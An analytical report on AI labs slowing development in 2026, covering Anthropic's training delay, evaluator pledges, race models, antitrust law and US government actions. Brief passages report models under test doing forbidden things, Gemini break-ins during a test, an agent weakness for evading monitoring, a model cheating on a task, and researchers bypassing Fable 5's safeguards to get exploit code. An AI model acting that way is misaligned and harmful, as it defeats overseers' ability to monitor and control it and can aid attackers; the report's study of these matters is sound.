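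Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay in pretraining, but Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all reported since July that models under test had done things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Anthropic's written policy did not require the delay, because the company had removed its commitment to pause in February. The old policy had called for a pause if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new policy took effect on 24 February, the same day that staff got access to Mythos Preview. In June the company was still arguing that a pause by one developer would merely change who leads, according to Quartz (2026), so its published positions were a poor guide to what it did.

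Anthropic has described in some detail how it is using the time. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and is replacing outside software with its own (Mathur). It is also cleaning up the data and practice tasks used in training. The number of security issues is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were. Reassigning staff may matter more than the six-week delay. The roughly 100 people now moving to safety work are only about 2 percent of the workforce, but they include senior technical leaders, and the dozens who moved earlier came mostly from teams that make models more capable. If they stay in safety work after January, the slowdown will continue beyond the delay.

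Google launched Neon on 18 November and MiniMax followed with M4 on 3 December. OpenAI had already lost time to safety problems that autumn, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post estimates that they slowed it by about as much as Anthropic's delay. OpenAI's two pauses with known dates total 25 days, compared with at least 42 for Anthropic, but OpenAI's hold on its largest run may account for some of the difference.

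Outsiders would find it very hard to check Anthropic's delay in pretraining. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, as Tech Trenches complains in *Same Song, New Ticker*. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had mentioned a delay in its prospectus and a false statement there carries legal risk. Outsiders have even less evidence for the 14-day wait, because Anthropic has not said that anyone will check it or that it will publish a log of what a new model did in its first two weeks.

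### Rivals carried on, but did they do more?

None of the leading competitors is known to have stopped because Anthropic or OpenAI did, but this is weaker evidence of displacement than it seems. Displacement requires a rival to do something in place of the company that held back, which it would not otherwise have done. Training a frontier model takes months, so a model released within a few weeks of another company's pause was almost certainly in development beforehand. Google's autumn models show that Google did not slow down, but they cannot show that it sped up.

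Access to Mythos-level ability is the clearest case of a rival filling a gap. From 23 April, OpenAI offered the public a model about as capable overall as the one Anthropic did not sell them until June. Once OpenAI's model was available, Anthropic's caution no longer kept general capability of that level off the market, although it still kept Anthropic's own model from people who might misuse it. Holding back Mythos may have done more to limit access to hacking ability, where fewer competitors were close.

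Customers do not seem to have left Anthropic during that hold. Its revenue grew far faster in the second quarter, when Mythos was unavailable to most buyers for ten of the 13 weeks, than in the third, when Fable 5 was on sale throughout. Growth might have been faster still with an earlier release, but if withholding the best model had driven away many customers, there should be some sign of it in the second-quarter figures.

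Data from platforms that sell access to many companies' models are harder to interpret. Open models took a much larger share of text traffic on Vercel between April and August, but most spending there still went to Anthropic, so lower prices are a likelier explanation than the absence of Mythos. A one-day shift in spending towards Google on OpenRouter, a similar platform, would be weak evidence of displacement, because a single large customer or a product launch could cause it. Several weeks of spending data from the same customers before and after a pause would be much more informative.

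The delay in pretraining is too recent to test in this way. Its main effect on the market will come when the delayed model would have gone on sale, some months into 2027. Even then, outsiders will have to guess the original launch date and whether competitors changed their plans in the meantime.

### The evaluator pledges

The "race to the top", Amodei's case for staying at the frontier, depends on rivals copying Anthropic. Besides an effect on recruiting, he expects rivals to adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its public risk reports to improve outside scrutiny. Anthropic's pledge to admit embedded evaluators is the best test of this so far, because it was specific and OpenAI made the same commitment on 12 September, the day Anthropic published it.

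Anthropic's terms would give evaluators a desk, a badge, a company laptop and permissions similar to those of its internal risk teams, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Evaluators could talk to employees directly and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

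METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has since published a report on Anthropic. Its researchers reviewed internal data, interviewed staff and concluded that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (WPXI), with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought about 80 percent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Outsiders could not have worked that out from published benchmarks. But METR had arrived on 12 August, a month before the pledge, so the review can't be credited entirely to the pledge. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to Tech Trenches. The terms allow this if the material was sensitive, but readers have no way to judge whether it was.

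METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, carried out a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in the year and reported on it in October. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. An evaluator with an employee's access could presumably have verified them.

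Both companies have given outsiders some access and let them publish unwelcome findings, which is more than most industries do voluntarily. But neither has given them the full access an employee has, as the blogger Zvi complains.

### Whether the practices spread because of Anthropic

OpenAI's quick match may not be evidence of a race to the top, because OpenAI was also under pressure from other directions. Employees had resigned, former researchers were issuing public warnings, and by 11 September, the day before the pledge, Altman had already talked at a staff meeting about a voluntary pause alongside rival companies. He might have accepted outside evaluators that month whatever Anthropic did.

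The practice of giving powerful hacking tools to defenders first has spread further. By December, Google and MiniMax were restricting their most capable hacking functions to trusted users. Anthropic's handling of Mythos was the most prominent example, and MiniMax's decision suggests that the practice can spread from the United States to China. However, OpenAI had a pilot programme for defenders and was already preparing a product for selected partners before Anthropic announced Mythos, so several companies may have adopted the practice independently because they faced the same problem. It is also fairly cheap, since a developer can restrict one function and keep selling the rest of the model.

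Pauses in training have spread much less. OpenAI paused in August and September, before Anthropic had announced any delay, and both times in response to what its own models had done. If either company copied the other, it was more likely Anthropic. Google kept releasing models after three break-ins by Gemini during a test in May. It disclosed the break-ins only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

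Critics also doubt that Anthropic is as willing to give up its lead as Amodei suggests. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, listed actions that he thought showed otherwise, including about $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on faster AI research. Amodei replied in October with a list of nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially, including the Mythos delay, very strict filters on biology questions and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the nine decisions were costly but thinks that other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

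Calvin's list also includes a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". The evaluator pledge is a small piece of evidence against that claim, because Anthropic made the pledge during the quarter when Astra overshadowed its Opus models, and OpenAI matched it within a day.

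## Agreements and common rules among companies

A company that holds back alone may lose customers, staff and influence to rivals that carry on. If all of them hold back together, each keeps its position relative to the others, so companies that would never slow down alone might accept a common rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends this idea from the two-player models above to several companies and quantifies the difference between holding back alone and together.

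### A race among several companies

Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes a fixed 5 percent of its computing power to safety research, chooses how much to devote to capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research, but quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research. A company that puts half its computing power into capability research gets through the period in 18 months.

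Each month that a powerful model is in use adds danger, and so does each step up in capability. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both, and a year of it at the 5 percent share cuts all later danger by nearly two-thirds. Going slower therefore means more months of exposure but better preparation for the most dangerous models. At full speed the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent, which Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and treats as the upper end of a range.

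Each company tries to maximise:

*chance that nobody causes a catastrophe × discount for arriving late × (base value + prize × chance of winning it)*

A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them. The companies compete for commercial leadership, which is worth three times a company's base value, and a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

Now consider one more month of delay. It lowers the cumulative hazard, the running total of monthly danger, by some amount. With *N* companies, a company in the race accepts the delay only if the reduction is at least

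*Nr + κ(N − 1)π*

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.0025), κ measures how strongly the prize rewards speed (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half). For three companies the sum is about 0.083. Under a common rule the requirement drops to *r* alone, which is 33 times lower, because all the companies arrive a month later and their chances of winning don't change. Each company also benefits from the caution of the other two, whereas a company acting alone bears the full burden of caution that benefits all three.

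| Who slows down | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, two companies | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Nobody, three companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Nobody, four or five companies | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| One company of three | 0.06%, rivals 35% | differs by company | 57% |
| All three, by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
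| All three, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One company's restraint cuts the risk by 18 percentage points here, while the common rule cuts it by 69. The company's rivals also slow down in response to its restraint, from 50 to 35 percent, so displacement is negative. If the prize were smaller relative to the companies' base value, the rivals would instead speed up after a small act of restraint.

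Adding companies makes the race faster because each company has more rivals to take the prize from. This assumes that, at a given research share, the danger from the whole industry doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each company instead adds its own danger, each may race less hard as others join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, with up to five companies.

Much of this depends on the model's assumptions. Gan assumes that racing companies put 50 percent into capability research, then sets κ at whatever value makes them do so. The model is therefore not evidence that real companies race this hard. The 69 months are not a forecast either, because they result from a discount rate of only 3 percent a year and from leaving customers out of the companies' payoffs, so companies lose almost nothing by waiting. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, a common rule lowers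 it to 3.8 percent, a much smaller reduction in percentage points. If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ produces the assumed race.

The shorter delays are more relevant to an agreement among American companies, which would last only until developers outside it caught up. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind in May. If all three companies halve their research share, they finish 4.1 months later and the risk falls from 75 to 66 percent. A year's delay lowers it to 47 percent. Neither figure includes the danger from the outsiders' own models.

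In Gan's model, if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Companies are far less open than this in practice. They publish late and keep some research private, and an open-weight release need not reveal how the developer trained the model. Published findings would also help foreign rivals, an effect that Gan's model leaves out.

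### Holding back without an enforcer

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking companies would restrain themselves without a rule. They assume that each company can change its speed at any moment and can see the other's progress. A safety threshold advances steadily, but more slowly than a company moving at full speed. There is no risk while the more capable of the two companies' AI models is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

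When the danger is low, both companies race. When it is high, racing by both is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a company that has a small lead and has just reached the threshold. Racing on is worth 0.3448 times its current rate of profit. Suppose it instead slows to the threshold's pace until its rival catches up. If the rival then races, the slowdown is worth 0.3396, slightly less than racing on. If both stay at the threshold from then on, their formulas give about 0.370, which is more than racing on.

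This form of cooperation requires the leader to let the follower catch up, which would be hard for a company whose investors expect it to stay ahead. It also conflicts with Amodei's view that a leader has more influence than a follower.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder because a company that hides its progress until release can break the understanding and build a lead before anyone reacts. With the same numbers and a constant level of danger above the threshold, cooperation fails once a company could secretly gain a lead that raises its profits by roughly a third over what it would earn if its rival had kept up. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the period of secrecy. They assume, however, that companies always know exactly where the safety threshold is. Real companies don't, so two that disagree about how safe their models are could each accuse the other of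 racing.

### Agreeing on safety spending instead of speed

Companies might find it easier to agree on a minimum share of computing power for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies where that computing power should come from. It considers a regulator that controls a single company, caps customers' loss of services and delays no capability by more than a year. With capability research held at 50 percent of computing power, the regulator can raise the safety share from 5 to nearly 15 percent throughout the takeoff if customers give up services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received in that period.

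If the company does more of the extra safety work early, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the low-risk case. Early work helps more because the knowledge protects everything that comes later. Cutting capability research as well would lower the risk by less than another percentage point at this budget. That result assumes customers can use the computing power freed when the takeoff ends. If they can't, or if research already takes up most of a company's computing power, the company gives up less by taking computing power from capability research than from customers. According to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which would favour taking it from research.

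The regulator in this model can stop the company from racing harder, and much of the benefit disappears without that control. In the model of several companies, Gan raises every company's safety share to 25 percent and leaves them free to choose the rest. The companies respond by moving all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk is 4 percent. A minimum safety share therefore needs a limit on capability research alongside it. An inspector would also have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which is difficult because some safety research makes models more capable.

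### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), did not depend on what other developers did. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company writes of those recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

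Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
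| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These commitments don't cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are within months of each other and at least one can't show that its models are safe. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. It can still choose to, as it made explicit in April, and its November delay shows that it sometimes will, but a competitor deciding whether to slow down can't count on it. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought the February change broke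 Anthropic's commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. This loss of trust matters especially for conditional promises, because they work only if each company believes what the others have promised.

OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI first had to confirm this rigorously, announce the change and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and its safeguards still had to be more protective than that competitor's. In its own 2025 framework, Google DeepMind presented its measures as recommendations for the whole field and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. OpenAI's wording may change, because the company began rewriting its framework in August, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI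 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

An example with three companies shows how such conditions can spread restraint or prevent it. Company A will adopt a costly safeguard whatever happens, B will adopt it once one other company has, and C once two others have. A starts, B follows, and then C. But if A changes its promise so that it also waits for one other company, nobody starts, even though each would adopt the safeguard if the other two did. On paper, Anthropic's change in February was like A's. The companies could avoid the deadlock by agreeing that all their promises take effect on the same day, once enough of them have signed.

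Conditional commitments also differ in what they require when a company is unsure about its competitors. Anthropic's matching commitment applies only when it has strong evidence that its competitors are careful, so uncertainty leaves it free to continue. OpenAI's 2025 clause instead kept its safeguards in place until it had confirmed that a competitor lacked them. OpenAI's approach preserves more restraint when companies know little about each other, but it could still fail if each company lowered its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one. Anthropic's approach could help much only if outsiders produced the evidence it requires, for example through evaluators who work inside every leading company.

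### OpenAI's thresholds and perplexity

Altman and Brockman propose that companies agree on capability thresholds at which they would stop and check their safeguards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, adds that the first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not specified where the threshold lies or what a developer must do to pass.

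Monitoring is a sensible place to begin because other safeguards rely on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that cheats on a task. A monitor can catch the model if it writes its intention in its reasoning, but may miss it otherwise. However, Constantin puts the extra computing power for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent, so a competitor that skips it gains a real advantage.

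To judge when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests, and it has decided to publish how its own scores have changed over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

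*perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)*

If a model gives the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/64, and the model's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1. Developers can measure perplexity throughout pretraining with little extra compute, and it usually changes smoothly, so a company could tell before a training run ends that the model is approaching a threshold.

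Comparing models from different companies is harder. Another developer's model might divide the same passage into two tokens instead of four. If it gave the whole passage the same probability, 1/64, its perplexity would be 8, even though it predicted the text equally well. Measuring per character or per byte solves this. All developers would also need to use the same test passages and keep them out of their training data, because a model is unusually good at predicting text it has seen before.

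More seriously, perplexity is a poor measure of what a model learns after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and can even make those predictions worse. A company could therefore comply with the threshold while its model became far more dangerous. A model trained mostly on computer code could also score poorly on a general passage. Perplexity may be useful as an early warning during pretraining, but an agreement would need direct tests of dangerous abilities to decide whether a developer may continue.

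A capability threshold also affects the leader first. Followers can keep developing their models until they reach the same level, which resembles the cooperation that Fudenberg and Koh describe. The leader loses its head start unless it passes the check quickly, so companies will probably judge a threshold partly by how close they are to it.

### From shared standards to the White House accord

Amodei's September essay called for leading companies in democracies to coordinate their pace. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported pacing in general, which committed them to very little. Later that month, the companies still had not agreed on basic standards for independent evaluation, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

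In September, OpenAI proposed shared technical standards, including common measures of recursive self-improvement, rules for human oversight and procedures for reporting incidents. InfoCom reports that OpenAI did not intend these as a licensing system, a mandatory check before release or a way of approving models. Each government would decide whether to put them into law. Such standards would not by themselves slow any company, but they would make companies easier to compare, which any later agreement on speed would need.

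The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same limitation, because it is voluntary and has no penalties. Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to four layers of control: internal checks on its models' capabilities and alignment, a team to make sure those checks work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord's text does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

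Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still chooses its own speed and gains as much as before from going faster. Turning the four layers into law would not change that. If the audits made safety research more productive, racing companies would speed up, undoing about 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

Gan's model can't measure how well the audits work. An auditor who finds a dangerous fault could persuade a board to stop a release, and OpenAI has already withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over such a problem. But the accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so competitors may never learn why a company stopped or whether they should do the same.

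### Antitrust law

American antitrust law lets a company slow down on its own, and even follow a competitor's example, but it restricts agreements between companies. Courts usually condemn, without examining the benefits, deals between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge many other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the gains. A joint promise to train fewer models or release them later would limit output in some sense, so a court might not apply the rule of reason to it.

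Two older cases suggest that AI companies should worry about antitrust law if they agree to slow development. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. AI companies would be in a different position, because they would be delaying something they consider dangerous rather than something that protected the public. But in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from an engineers' association, which had argued that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe. The Court said such arguments should be made to Congress.

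Companies face less antitrust risk when they develop safety standards together. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and standards work. Gan also cites a law firm that says the accord's regular meetings may still raise antitrust concerns. Conditional promises carry some risk too, because a company's public statement that it will slow down if its rivals do could look like an offer to them.

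A consumer lawsuit filed in September 2026 has made this risk more than theoretical. That month, Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* linked to a story about Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI being accused of slowing AI progress, and to another about weeks of safety discussions between the first three. Such talks don't prove that the companies agreed to hold back. The pauses in 2026 began at different times and mostly had separate explanations, which suggests that each company decided for itself. But plaintiffs who proved an unlawful agreement could claim three times their losses, and that threat alone could keep company lawyers from approving a joint pause.

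The case for a waiver starts from the same externality as Gan's model. Competition normally benefits customers, but here it also endangers other people, and a court that looks mainly at prices and output could overlook that danger. The 1978 decision suggests that only Congress can fully solve this problem. The Justice Department can tell companies it doesn't intend to challenge a particular plan, but that wouldn't stop private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence for some government-sponsored voluntary agreements, though nobody has shown that it would cover a pause in AI training.

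Opponents can reply that a waiver would let a handful of companies legally discuss their plans with each other, and that talk about release dates can easily turn into talk about prices. Gan's model doesn't include prices or customer demand, so it can't show that a waiver would be harmless. A narrow waiver would reduce the danger. It could cover only training limits and safety standards, require a government official at every meeting, and expire unless Congress renewed it. A government could also set the limit itself, so companies wouldn't need an agreement.

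### Does pacing protect the leaders?

Smaller developers object that a freeze would keep today's leading companies ahead. Those companies already have the best models, the most customers and long contracts for chips, and competitors couldn't overtake them without being allowed to train better models. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. That argument isn't wrong just because Horowitz's firm has an interest in the outcome through its investments in AI start-ups.

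A freeze could even make the leaders bigger. In Gan's calibration, racing companies use half their computing power for capability research. If a rule stopped that research, they could use those chips to serve customers, cut prices and take business from smaller firms. They could also keep buying chips during the freeze and resume research with a larger advantage. Customers would benefit from lower prices for existing models, at least for a while. Entrants would struggle more, because they often compete by offering something new.

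In the table above, two companies race more slowly than three, and three more slowly than five. This is awkward for supporters of pacing, because someone who cared only about slowing development would welcome fewer competitors. Smaller companies therefore have reason to ask whether their disappearance would be a side effect of the policy or one of the reasons people support it.

The strength of the objection depends on how the rule is designed. A freeze on all training would keep every company at its current level, while a capability threshold would stop only those that have reached it, so smaller companies could keep improving and narrow the gap with the leaders. Anthropic also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance costs. Small developers can more easily bear costs that grow with company size, such as extra computing power for monitoring, than fixed costs, such as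 a large team to write safety cases.

A threshold would still be unfair to newcomers, because the leaders could sell the models they had already built, while a newcomer that reached the same level would first have to pass the check. Applying the check to existing models as well would remove that advantage, but it would cost the leaders existing revenue, and the proposal depends most on their agreement.

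## How governments steer their AI industries

Companies that agree on a rule still need their governments to let them keep it. In early 2026 the US government blacklisted Anthropic from defence work because the company refused to allow certain military uses of Claude. In June, within four months of the blacklisting, the government imposed a limit of its own by ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to two new models.

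A government can override a company's restraint by compelling it to act or by using procurement and penalties to discourage refusal. It can also bypass that restraint by funding or buying from a rival that will do what the first company won't. Or it can impose restraint through licences, release controls or orders to stop, whether or not the company would have chosen to hold back.

### Washington's aim of winning

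The Trump administration published its main AI policy document, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. This AI Action Plan lists more than 90 steps for federal agencies, many of which remove obstacles for developers. For example, agencies are to look for regulations that hinder AI and may withhold AI funding from states with burdensome rules. The plan also provides for research into controlling AI models and for federal tests of their national security risks, but it contains nothing that would slow development.

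Washington also pays for part of the industry's hardware. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories, and in 2025 Congress raised a related tax credit to 35 percent. That August the government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, in exchange for grants it had awarded but not yet paid. Trump signed an order on the day of the Action Plan to speed up permits for large data centres and their power supply, and the Energy Department has offered land at four of its sites.

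This support could work for or against restraint. A company that pauses will face better-equipped American rivals when it resumes. But extra chips and power also help preserve America's lead over China, and with a longer lead, a joint American pause could last longer before China catches up.

Trump has repeatedly said that he does not want to slow down. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) records that on 21 May 2026 he called off the signing of an AI order because he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". In September he rejected Amodei's call for pacing, saying that whoever wins AI wins. Aalok Mehta, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Los Angeles Times that policymakers in Washington see a winner-takes-all race and think the country must speed up to win it.

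Few American officials have argued for restraint. Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a moratorium on building new data centres. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, takes a middle position. He wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" without holding developers back, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

### The dispute over military use

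Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million from July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" clauses into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a clause, and the company refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the court record. Press reports at the time said that Hegseth had also threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

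On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth also barred military contractors and their partners from any commercial activity with it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). The formal decision followed on 3 March. It relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

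| | First law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Second law (FASCSA, 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, California | Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against the designation | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

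In California, Judge Rita Lin had already provisionally blocked the designation in March. Her final ruling said that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. A week later, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said Anthropic was still a designated risk. This was true under the second law, which Lin's ruling did not cover.

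The D.C. Circuit upheld the Department of War's exclusion of Anthropic from its supply chain, though it accepted that the company had no hostile intent. The court pointed to an agency where Claude would not answer researchers' questions, and to Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The department feared that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found that fear reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority also thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public warnings about AI. Anthropic has contested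 the ruling, according to a mid-November note from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The Pentagon has a reasonable case for not depending on a supplier that can veto lawful operations. That justifies buying from another company, but it is a much weaker reason to tell contractors to cut every commercial tie with the supplier.

According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the appeal ruling may let the government use a law about compromised suppliers against any domestic company whose usage limits conflict with the government's operational needs. A company that delayed an update the military was counting on might face the same argument, though no court has yet considered such a case.

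The penalty has so far failed to make Anthropic drop either of its limits. The company could afford to keep them because the whole contract was worth little more than 1 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Its restraint also survived partly because a court blocked Hegseth's original ban, which would have hurt Anthropic far more, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft do business with both the company and the Pentagon.

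### Buying from someone else

The Pentagon did better at replacing Anthropic. Lin's ruling did not require it to use Claude, and MeriTalk reports that by June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other systems. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement in February, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI took over the uses that Anthropic had refused, because the answer depends on classified use that outsiders can't see. Altman said that OpenAI's agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Critics replied that the contract also allowed all lawful purposes, so those limits might add little to existing law. Anthropic lost the business either way, but if the critics are right, nearly all the activity it objected to could have moved to OpenAI.

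In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. The programme continued with other contractors, including Palantir, and later became a permanent part of the military's budget.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The clearest American case of enforcement began three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 went only to trusted cyber defenders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government directed the company on 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including US residents and the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality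 in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, and press reports said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued it. The government did not publish the text. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a licence for exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often used this power to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never before to restrict all foreigners' access to a model. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) treats the order as an export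 control on a model and concludes that the producing state can withdraw other countries' access within days.

A report by Amazon researchers triggered the suspension. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, but if it is correct, the suspension barely reduced access to this kind of hacking help, because other models could provide it.

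The government had a better reason for caution than the report, because Fable 5's underlying model could do far more than the researchers had got it to do, and only the safeguards blocked those capabilities. A small breach did not show that a large one was possible, but after only three days' experience with the released model, officials could hardly rule one out.

On 26 June Commerce allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, about 18 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick lifted the controls by letter after the company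 agreed, among other things, to look actively for security risks and address them, according to DW. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

The general public had access to a Mythos-class model from Anthropic for only about three days of the second quarter, but the company's revenue grew faster that quarter than in the third.

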